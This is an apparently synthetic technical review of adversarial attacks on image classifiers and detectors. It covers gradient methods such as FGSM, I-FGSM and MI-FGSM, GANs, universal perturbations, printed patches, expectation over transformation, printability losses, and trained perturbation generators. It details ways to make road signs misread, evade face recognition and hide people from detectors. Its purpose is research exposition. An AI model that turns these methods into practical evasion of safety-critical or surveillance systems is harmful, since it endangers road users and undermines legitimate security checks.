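# Adversarial examples from GANs and meta-learned generators: physical robustness, transfer between models, and comparison with gradient-based attacks

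## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and generative adversarial networks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images. For example, adding a faint layer of noise to a photograph of a washing machine can make an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, return some other label, although a person still sees a washing machine. The problem is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list early cases from spam filters in 2004. They credit two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, that gradient optimisation finds such inputs for neural networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noted in *Adversarial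 examples in the physical world* (2016) that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise changes the image much more.

The classical way to make an adversarial example is to solve a small optimisation problem for each image. Other methods train a neural network to alter the images. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network then produces each alteration in a single pass. Many of these networks are based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), whose inventors designed it to produce realistic data.

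### Budget, access and success rate

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its true label and $x^{adv}$ the altered image. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, and most tests on digital images cap it with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel:

$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The norm on the left measures only the largest change, so a perturbation may change every pixel by the full budget. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 permits a shift of up to 16 steps in either direction, about 6% of the range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) follow common practice in using that figure in their review and benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Kurakin and colleagues also used 16 as their maximum, because viewers perceive a change of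 that size as slight noise, if they perceive it at all.

The meaning of an attack result depends heavily on what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals but, under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, may still send it queries and read its answers. They use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

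A transfer attack also needs no queries. The attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and then shows it to a victim model that was not used to make it. Transferability is the degree to which this works. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) repeats the usual explanation, that different models learn similar boundaries between classes around a given image, so a change that crosses one model's boundary often crosses the other's too.

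An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one label that the attacker has chosen, which is harder. The attack success rate on a victim $f$, for a set $A$ of adversarial examples, is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the victim mislabels 600 of 1,000 adversarial examples, the rate is 60%. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x_i^{adv})=y_i^{*}$, with $y_i^{*}$ the chosen label. One caution applies to the untargeted rate, since models also make mistakes without any help. In one batch of 102 randomly chosen images, Kurakin and colleagues found that Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, got 14.7% wrong before any attack. Unless the experimenter first removes such images, an untargeted rate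 of 20% could consist largely of ordinary errors.

### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The loss $J(x,y)$ increases as the model assigns less probability to the true label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To choose these adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the image increases.

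Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation. It keeps the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel by the full perturbation budget in that direction.

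They use arithmetic to explain why such a small change matters. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the products into a score. If each input changes by $\epsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every change pushes the score in the same direction. The total shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.05 to each input, every input contributes 0.0005 and the score moves by 0.5. With 10,000 inputs, the score would move by 5, even though no single input changes more than before. If the direction of each change were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift for 1,000 inputs would be about 0.016.

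Goodfellow and colleagues also tested FGSM on a truly linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on perturbed ones. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white, which would ruin a photograph but leaves a digit readable.

The argument applies less well to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by tracing how a network's output changes along a line from the original image. The clean image and its FGSM version were not in the same linear region, and the path between them crossed significantly more bends than a path in a random direction. The sum above therefore reasonably illustrates how small changes accumulate, but it poorly describes how a deep network's output changes along the path.

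If the loss surface bends, a single long step will often miss. Kurakin and colleagues therefore applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size $\alpha$, a procedure now usually called I-FGSM:

$$x^{adv}_{0}=x,\qquad x^{adv}_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_{t},y)\big)\Big\}$$

This method recomputes the gradient after every step and clips any pixel that has moved outside the budget back to the limit. In one setup with a budget of 16, each pixel moved by 1 per step for 20 steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar method that starts from a random point near the original image, according to *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

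The repeated steps have a cost. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, puts it as a rule of thumb that stronger adversaries typically transfer less well. Dong and colleagues give an instance: I-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network every time and ResNet-152, a network of a different design, 16.2% of the time. They compare the fault to overfitting. The search climbs into some small local peak of the surrogate's loss, which other models need not share. Their remedy, the momentum method MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient with a running total:

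$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{adv}_{t+1}=x^{adv}_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $g_0=0$, the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to each step, and a step size of $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps keeps the perturbation within budget. Momentum stabilizes the update direction, which helps the search escape poor local maxima. With $\mu=0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. In the same test, momentum raised the success rate on ResNet-152 to 35.6% without lowering it on the surrogate.

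### Generative adversarial networks

FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all begin from nothing with each new image. A generator attack moves that work into training, and the template for much of the training is the GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for another purpose: to produce new samples that resemble a collection of real ones. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. The inventors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. In symbols the game is

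$$\min_G\max_D\; V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is an average over real samples and is highest when $D$ gives them a probability near 1. The second is an average over generated samples and is highest when $D$ gives them a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to decrease it. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

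For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a simple form,

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. Where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, it outputs 0.75. When the two distributions coincide it outputs one half everywhere, and the value of the game is $\log\frac12+\log\frac12=-\log 4$, the lowest that any generator can achieve against a perfect discriminator.

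In practice, training alternates between one or more discriminator updates and a single generator update. Early on, when the discriminator confidently rejects every generated sample, the second term is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. The inventors therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. They also warned that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator can cause it to collapse, mapping many different values of $z$ to the same output. Their convergence proof covers an idealised game over arbitrary distributions, and they acknowledged that it does not carry over to networks with a finite set of weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still classes the usual training procedures as practical methods without a guarantee of reaching the equilibrium.

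The word "adversarial" has two senses here, and the GAN paper notes that readers were confusing them. In a GAN, it refers to the contest between two networks during training, while in "adversarial example" it refers to an input that makes a trained model fail. The objective above does not reward causing a classifier to output a wrong label, so a GAN needs an additional loss term that does in order to produce adversarial examples.

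### One image, every image, or one region

The basic forms of the gradient attacks above spread a faint perturbation across a whole image and fit it to that image alone. The same perturbation is not guaranteed to work on a different image.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), showed that such patterns exist for the leading classifiers of the time and can be nearly invisible. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, states the two conditions that a universal perturbation $v$ must meet, here with $\xi$ as the size limit:

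$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The pattern has to stay small, and for images drawn from the distribution $\mu$ it has to change the model's answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. This fooling rate compares the new answer with the model's earlier answer, whereas the attack success rate compares it with the true label, so the two rates are not exactly comparable. The algorithm goes through a set of training images one by one. If the current pattern doesn't change the model's answer for an image, the algorithm adds the small change that would move that image across its class boundary, then shrinks the total back within the limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that about 2,000 training images are enough for a fooling rate of roughly 50% on classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection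 of labelled photographs. "Universal" refers to images, not models, although Vassilev and colleagues note that these patterns tend to transfer between architectures.

An adversarial patch changes only one region of the picture, but the colours there may change almost without limit. Kurakin and colleagues contrasted their own printed images, in which every pixel could change a little, with printed eyeglass frames that misled a face recogniser by changing a few pixels a lot. Patches suit physical attacks because an attacker can print one and put it in a scene without controlling anything else in view. They also allow large changes, which help a camera pick up the pattern. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* that physical attacks need stronger perturbations than digital ones for this reason. A patch can also be universal if the attacker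 optimises one pattern over many scenes.

### Surviving the camera and fooling unseen models

Researchers claim two properties for adversarial examples from trained generators, besides success on the surrogate. The first is that the examples survive the physical channel, meaning everything that happens to a pattern between the file and the model's input (printing, placement, light, viewpoint and camera). Some methods prepare for this by optimising the average loss over simulated distortions, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The second is that the examples fool models that weren't used to make them. Either property can hold without the other, although they go together in some data. For example, FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM and also loses less of its effectiveness when its examples are photographed.

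An attack can survive printing and photographing without transferring well to other models. Kurakin and colleagues printed FGSM images made on Inception v3 with a budget of 16, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs back to the same network. Among randomly chosen images, printing and photographing undid only 12.5% of the attacks that had worked on file. In tests by Dong and colleagues, FGSM images made on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and ResNet-152 25.3% of the time, so at most about 35% of the images that fooled Inception v3 can also have fooled ResNet-152. The gap between survival and transfer is wide, although the results come from separate experiments and the printed sample was only 102 images.

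In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, a network of a different design, 54.6% of the time, slightly more often than they fooled ResNet-50 itself. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the 2016 printing experiment with perturbation budgets from 2 to 16 out of 255. Printing destroyed FGSM and PGD perturbations computed only on the digital images, and the classifier labelled photographs of the prints correctly. When the attack instead computed its loss from predictions on the printed and photographed image, the resulting examples fooled the classifier when printed but did poorly as digital files.

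That outcome is hard to reconcile with the 12.5% from 2016. The earlier experiment used a Ricoh office printer and a Nexus 5X phone, while the later one used an iPhone 13 Pro. The most likely explanation is that survival depends on the equipment as well as the pattern.

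## What a perturbation must survive when it is printed and photographed

If a printed pattern fools a classifier in one photograph, the attack can succeed with that camera, from that position and in that light. Physical robustness is a stronger property, namely the probability of success over a stated distribution of conditions. For a targeted attack, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, measure it as

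$$\Pr_{t\sim T}\big(f(t(x^{adv}))=y^{*}\big)$$

Each condition $t$ drawn from the distribution $T$ turns the pattern into an image the model could receive, for example by rotating it 10 degrees and darkening it a little. A pattern that works in 80 of 100 sampled conditions has an estimated robustness of 80%. This estimate depends on $T$ as much as on the pattern, so the same sticker might reach 95% with a camera facing it in an office and 10% with a camera in a car passing at dusk.

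Difficult conditions also add to the ordinary errors that inflate an untargeted success rate. When Athalye and colleagues randomly rotated, rescaled, shifted, brightened or darkened 1,000 unaltered photographs and added noise, Inception v3 labelled only 70.0% of the results correctly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, exclude such errors by counting a view only if the classifier reads the clean object correctly from the same distance and angle. In the notation above, they estimate

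$$\Pr_{t\sim T}\big(f(t(x^{adv}))=y^{*}\;\big|\;f(t(x))=y\big)$$

### From the file to the model's input

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can hold, and it prints even those inexactly. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the average change of 1.7 per pixel made by a digital attack that could alter the whole face. A large error does not necessarily cancel the attack, because errors in random directions mostly offset one another in a linear model's score. A printer that consistently replaces one shade with another probably does more harm. Athalye and colleagues found that the colours of their 3D prints also varied from one print to the next, and a fixed correction cannot undo that variation.

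The surface may then bend the pattern. Unlike a poster on a flat sign, a T-shirt stretches and creases as its wearer moves. Some attacks on clothing simulate this distortion with thin plate splines, smooth warps controlled by a set of points.

An oblique viewpoint narrows the pattern and turns it relative to the camera's pixel grid, so one camera pixel may cover several printed dots. Distance has the same effect more strongly. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that mixing the dots' colours in this way erases fine detail and weakens the attack. If two neighbouring dots carry changes of +16 and −16, a camera pixel that covers both equally records a change of 0. If every dot in a 20-by-20 block carries +16, the block's centre keeps the full change until the block shrinks to about the size of a camera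 pixel.

Coarse patterns can work from far away. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, shaped like graffiti, on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all seven views from 15 feet or more, but in only one of the five views from 5 feet.

Changes in lighting do comparatively little damage to a perturbation because they affect the pattern and its surroundings together, which preserves much of the contrast between neighbouring pixels. In simulations by Kurakin and colleagues, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and I-FGSM attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were more destructive, undoing as many as 80% to 90% of attacks made with iterative methods.

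A camera can introduce all three. Its image signal processor (ISP), the chain of steps that converts raw sensor data into a picture, also fills in missing colour values, removes noise and corrects the white balance. Noise removal suppresses small irregular differences between neighbouring pixels, which make up most of a faint digital perturbation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with six cameras. The results for people without a patch stayed relatively stable, but an existing patch called AdvPatch hid its wearer in 35% of the photographs from a Canon camera and in none from an iPhone.

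### The first test with printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for any of these stages when they ran the first printed-photograph test in 2016. They printed clean and altered images in pairs, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet so that software could crop and straighten the pictures. They then photographed the sheets by hand in normal indoor light, with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful attacks that the channel undoes:

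$$d=\frac{\#\{k:\; f(x_k)=y_k,\; f(x_k^{adv})\neq y_k,\; f(t(x_k^{adv}))=y_k\}}{\#\{k:\; f(x_k)=y_k,\; f(x_k^{adv})\neq y_k\}}$$

The denominator is the number of images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The numerator is the number of those images that it labelled correctly again once they were printed and photographed.

The table gives the destruction rates for FGSM, I-FGSM and a third method, which iteratively pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The "selected" columns cover images for which the attack had already worked on the digital file, with the classifier at least 80% confident in its wrong answer.

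| Budget (out of 255) | FGSM, random images | I-FGSM, random | Least-likely class, random | FGSM, selected images | I-FGSM, selected | Least-likely class, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% | 14.6% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |

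Shrinking the budget usually makes an attack more fragile, and the least-likely-class method is the most fragile at every budget. FGSM attacks survived better on the selected images, where the attacks were confident, than on random ones. With I-FGSM at a budget of 16, however, the destruction rate rose from 40.4% on random images to 60.0% on selected ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. The samples were small. Only about 50 to 65 of the 102 random images behind the 12.5% figure can have entered the denominator.

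They also tested some of the prints with a phone app that ran a different model, and its labels changed too, but they gave no success rate. They regarded their results as a lower bound on what an attack designed for the camera could achieve.

### Optimising over many conditions at once

Athalye and colleagues built the channel into the attack itself. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen label for one fixed image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average log-probability over a whole distribution of conditions:

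$$\max_{x^{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x^{adv})\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x^{adv}),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible change. The distance $d$ compares the altered and original images after the transformation, because the model receives them in that form.

At each step the algorithm draws a fresh set of conditions, applies each one to the current pattern and computes the objective. It then backpropagates through the model and the simulated distortion to get a gradient with respect to the pattern for each condition, and averages these gradients. The distortions must therefore be differentiable, which is easy to arrange for rotation or brightness. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used the fact that in a given pose each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture, plus a constant. Rendering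 a texture $x$ then takes the form $Mx+b$, and the renderer recomputes $M$ and $b$ for each pose.

In simulation, the altered photographs received their randomly chosen target labels in 96.4% of sampled conditions on average. The average for 200 textured 3D objects was 83.4%, and it varied widely between objects. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. It correctly labeled the turtle in 2% of its photographs and the baseball in 10%.

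Making a perturbation robust to a wider range of conditions generally requires making it larger, and therefore more visible. If the range is extreme enough, no perturbation works. For instance, none could survive a channel that replaced every pixel with a random value. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, which are designed to work across many images, are not inherently robust to transformation.

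### Why the choice of loss matters

The pattern with the best average loss across viewing conditions may not be the one that works in the most conditions. Suppose an attacker tests two patterns in four conditions and records the margin, which is the model's score for the wrong class minus its score for the right one. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive. Pattern A has a large positive margin in one condition and narrowly fails in the other three, while pattern B narrowly succeeds in all four. The last two columns assume a model with two classes so that we can convert margins into probabilities.

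| Pattern | Margins | Successes | Mean margin | Mean log-probability of the wrong class | Mean loss on the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9, −1, −1, −1 | 1 of 4 | 1.5 | −0.98 | 2.48 |
| B | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 | −0.47 | 0.97 |

An attacker who maximises the mean margin will choose A, although B succeeds four times as often. Maximising the mean of the loss $J$ on the true label, the quantity that FGSM and I-FGSM increase, leads to the same mistake. Neither quantity has an upper limit, so one very large success can outweigh three failures. The log-probability that EOT uses cannot rise above zero, so further improvement in a condition where the attack already succeeds comfortably adds almost nothing, and B scores higher. Capping each margin at +1 would also rank B above A, since A's mean would fall to −0.5.

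The log-probability has the opposite weakness, because it has no lower limit. A pattern with margins of +2, +2, +2 and −10 succeeds in three of four conditions and averages −2.60. A pattern with −0.5 in all four never succeeds, yet it scores higher, with an average of −0.97. A low average loss therefore cannot replace counting successes in conditions that the attacker did not use during optimisation.

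### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Sharif and colleagues, who made the printed eyeglass frames that misled a face recogniser, added two terms to the loss so that the optimiser would avoid patterns that a printer or camera is likely to spoil. The first term is total variation, which measures how sharply a perturbation $r$ changes between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

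A pixel that matches both of these neighbours contributes 0, and one that differs from them by 0.3 and 0.4 contributes 0.5. Minimising the sum favours gradual changes of colour. Sharif and colleagues wanted this because natural images look smooth and because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

The second term, the non-printability score, compares each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern with a set $P$ of colours that the printer can produce:

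$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

The score is 0 when the colour matches any member of $P$. To obtain this set, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. (Designs from 2026 use measured ink gamuts.) Because the score is a product, it can be low for a colour that is moderately close to many printable colours but matches none of them, so it only roughly indicates how well a colour will print. Sharif and colleagues separately recorded how the printer altered each colour, and chose the input colour that would print closest to the one they wanted.

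The full objective adds the two terms to a classification loss summed over a set of photographs of the wearer. The optimisation also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees. Three wearers then tried the printed frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the photographs, although one first needed larger frames. Their success rate at impersonating a specific person ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target.

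Eykholt and colleagues combined printability with an average over viewing conditions, for attacks on road signs:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+NPS(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ confines the perturbation $\delta$ to chosen areas of the sign, and $T_i$ moves and rotates it to match the sign's position in each image. The images $x_i$ include real photographs taken from different distances and angles, as well as synthetic variations in cropping and brightness. Abstract stickers made with this method caused the intended misreading of a stop sign in all 15 stationary views and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

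These experiments tested complete attacks, so it is hard to tell how much the extra terms helped. Bagley and colleagues varied these terms on digital images. The total variation term made a negligible difference, as expected of a term designed to help with cameras. AdvPatch, however, performed much better than a similar patch made without the printability term. Restricting the colours should not help an attack on a digital image, so the gap may reflect different training runs.

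### Distortions learned from data

Printer errors and the processing inside a phone are harder to write as formulas than rotation, scaling and brightness, so some researchers train networks to imitate them. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues used an image-translation network, which learns to convert one kind of picture into another, to simulate how a digital image looks after it is printed and photographed. The attack can then compute gradients through this network. Bagley and colleagues note that other patch designs use a spatial transformer, a network module that warps an image geometrically. Meta-Attack, a meta-learned method, simulates distortions of both colour and shape.

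Wei and colleagues modelled the camera with a network trained on 2,270 pairs of images, before and after processing by an image signal processor (ISP), together with the ISP's settings. Six adjustable settings control the network's colour, tone and noise removal. The images came from an open-source ISP simulator, so the network is a copy of a hand-coded camera model, but unlike the simulator it is differentiable and can provide gradients for the attack.

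They also changed how the attack treats the camera settings. EOT would draw the settings at random and maximise the average effect. Wei and colleagues optimise the patch against the worst settings instead:

$$\max_{P}\,\min_{\Theta}\;L(P,\Theta)$$

where $P$ is the patch, $\Theta$ the six settings and $L$ the error of a person detector, a model that locates people in an image. The algorithm adjusts the patch for 20 steps to hide the person, then the settings for 20 steps to make the person detectable again, and keeps alternating. The procedure follows GAN training, but here the opponent is a set of camera settings and there is no discriminator. Applied to the earlier example, the worst-case criterion would choose pattern B, whose lowest margin is +0.5, over pattern A, whose lowest is −1.

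Wei and colleagues photographed each patch 20 times with each of six cameras. The patch optimised without a camera model hid its wearer in 70.0% of the 120 photographs, and the one optimised with random camera settings did so in 68.3%. The worst-case patch reached 95.8% overall and at least 90% on every camera. Simulating the camera therefore helped only when the optimisation searched for difficult settings. This is good evidence that the worst-case method works against YOLOv5, the only detector they attacked, though the simulation leaves out exposure time, aperture and ISO.

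An existing patch called T-SEA did very well on digital images but hid its wearer in only one of 120 photographs. This is partly because the digital test used average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy that falls both when the detector misses people and when it draws false boxes. T-SEA made the detector draw many false boxes, which lowered the score without hiding the person.

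### Patches built from clusters of pixels

Bagley and colleagues divide a patch into several thousand clusters of pixels, grouped by position and colour, and give every pixel the average colour of its cluster. The resulting blocks should lose less detail when a camera or a resizing step mixes neighbouring pixels.

The clustering takes place inside the optimisation loop. Let $C$ hold the original colours, $A$ record which pixel belongs to which cluster and $\Gamma$ divide by the number of pixels in each cluster. The clustered patch is then

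$$\hat C=A\,\Gamma A^{\top}C$$

If the cluster assignments stay fixed for one step, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same matrix $A\Gamma A^{\top}$, which replaces each pixel's gradient with the average for its cluster. For example, if three pixels in a cluster have gradients of +3, +1 and −1, all three receive +1. This averaging removes detail during optimisation that would otherwise cancel out in a distant camera. The algorithm then recomputes the clusters, so their boundaries can move.

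On digital images, the best of these patches reduced the YOLOv2 detector's average precision to 16.28, compared with 24.97 for AdvPatch and 92.23 for random noise. Applying the clustering only after optimisation gave 30.64, worse than AdvPatch. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were too coarse to be effective.

The physical tests used life-sized cardboard figures at distances of 2 to 9 metres and various angles. A screen displayed the patches, which kept their position the same for every patch but meant the tests did not cover printing. The clustered patches beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles, though performance was erratic, with large spikes at some distances. When real people carried the patches, both designs failed in most poses that involved turning or moving to one side. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on other detectors but considered the results too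 weak to report.

### Whether a simulation covers the real channel

EOT and its successors assume that the attacker's simulated conditions include those the pattern will actually meet. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the true distribution would require a perfect model of every physical phenomenon, and that EOT offers no guarantee outside the distribution it uses. Eykholt and colleagues object that synthetic transformations may miss subtle physical effects, so they added real photographs.

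Athalye and colleagues reply that a crude approximation of the printer was enough for their turtle and baseball. They let the strength of each colour channel vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times its original value, and the brightness between half and double. An inaccurate simulation can still be useful if its range includes the real distortion. They expected a better printer or a finer colour model to allow a smaller perturbation. They also point out that collecting real photographs for every object is expensive and sometimes infeasible.

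I find this reply convincing for distortions that the simulation includes in some form, but simulating a wide range of rotations does not protect a patch against a noise filter left out of the simulation. AdvPatch, which was designed with simulated changes of scale and angle but no camera processing, hid its wearer in only 17.5% of photographs across the six cameras. The lack of a camera model can't explain most of that failure, because the patch that Wei and colleagues made without one reached 70.0% on the same cameras.

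Attackers can avoid simulation by putting the real printer and camera inside the optimisation loop. The printed examples that fooled the classifier in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* were made this way, using a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged. The method required 113 photographs taken by hand, and it adapts the perturbation to one printer and camera.

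An attack's success also depends on how the photograph is cropped before it reaches the model. In their main tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped every photograph by hand to match the images used to optimise the perturbation. When they cropped the images at random, while keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate of their abstract stickers fell from 100% to an average of 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on another.

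## Training a generator to produce perturbations

The attacks described so far optimise pixels directly, whether the pixels belong to a photograph, a sticker or the shell of a turtle. A generator attack optimises the weights of a network, and the network then outputs the pixels. Let $L$ be a loss that is low when the classifier $f$ gives the answer the attacker wants. For $N$ images, the two approaches are

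$$\text{for each image: }\min_{\delta_i} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\qquad\quad \text{once for all images: }\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i+G_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

Optimising each perturbation separately takes 1,000 optimisations for 1,000 images. Training a generator takes one optimisation, over the weights $\theta$, and if training goes well the generator also works on images outside the training set. Both methods limit the size of the perturbation in some way.

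On the training images, no generator can beat a perfect search over each image, because the search could choose the same perturbations that the generator outputs. Real searches stop after a limited number of steps, so a generator can beat them.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks of this kind against frozen classifiers. They compared the idea to a development in artistic style transfer, where one method repaints a photograph by running gradient descent on its pixels and a later one trains a network to approximate the result in a single pass. For a target class $t$, their network $g_\theta$ minimises

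$$\sum_i \beta\,L_2\big(g_\theta(x_i),\,x_i\big)+L_2\big(f(g_\theta(x_i)),\;r(f(x_i),t)\big)$$

where $L_2$ measures the distance between its two arguments. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. The second term pulls the classifier's output towards a modified copy of its original output. To make this copy, the function $r$ raises the target's entry to 1.5 times the largest entry and rescales everything to sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a digit probabilities of 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the target is "7". The entry for "7" becomes 1.05, and rescaling gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The original answer stays in second place, which should require a smaller change to the image than forcing the target's probability to 1. The method needs no labels, because $r$ works from the classifier's own output.

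Baluja and Fischer tried three network designs on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the networks' success rates from 62–69% to 89–96%, but made the digits harder to recognise. The adversarial examples transferred poorly between classifiers. One network succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier it had trained against, but between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on four others, one of which differed only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success from 15.7% to 34.7% on one of the two remaining classifiers and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other.

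Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, objected that a penalty such as $\beta$ sets no fixed bound on the change, so people or software might detect it. They rescale the generator's output to fit the budget before adding it to the image:

$$\delta=\min\Big(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|G(x)\|_\infty}\Big)\,G(x)$$

With a budget of 10, an output whose largest entry is 25 shrinks to 40% of its size, while one whose largest entry is 6 is unchanged. For untargeted attacks the generator minimises $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the true label. The logarithm reduces the influence of images that already fool the classifier, because its slope is $1/H$. A small increase in cross-entropy therefore counts 50 times as much for an image with $H = 0.1$ as the same increase does for one with $H = 5$.

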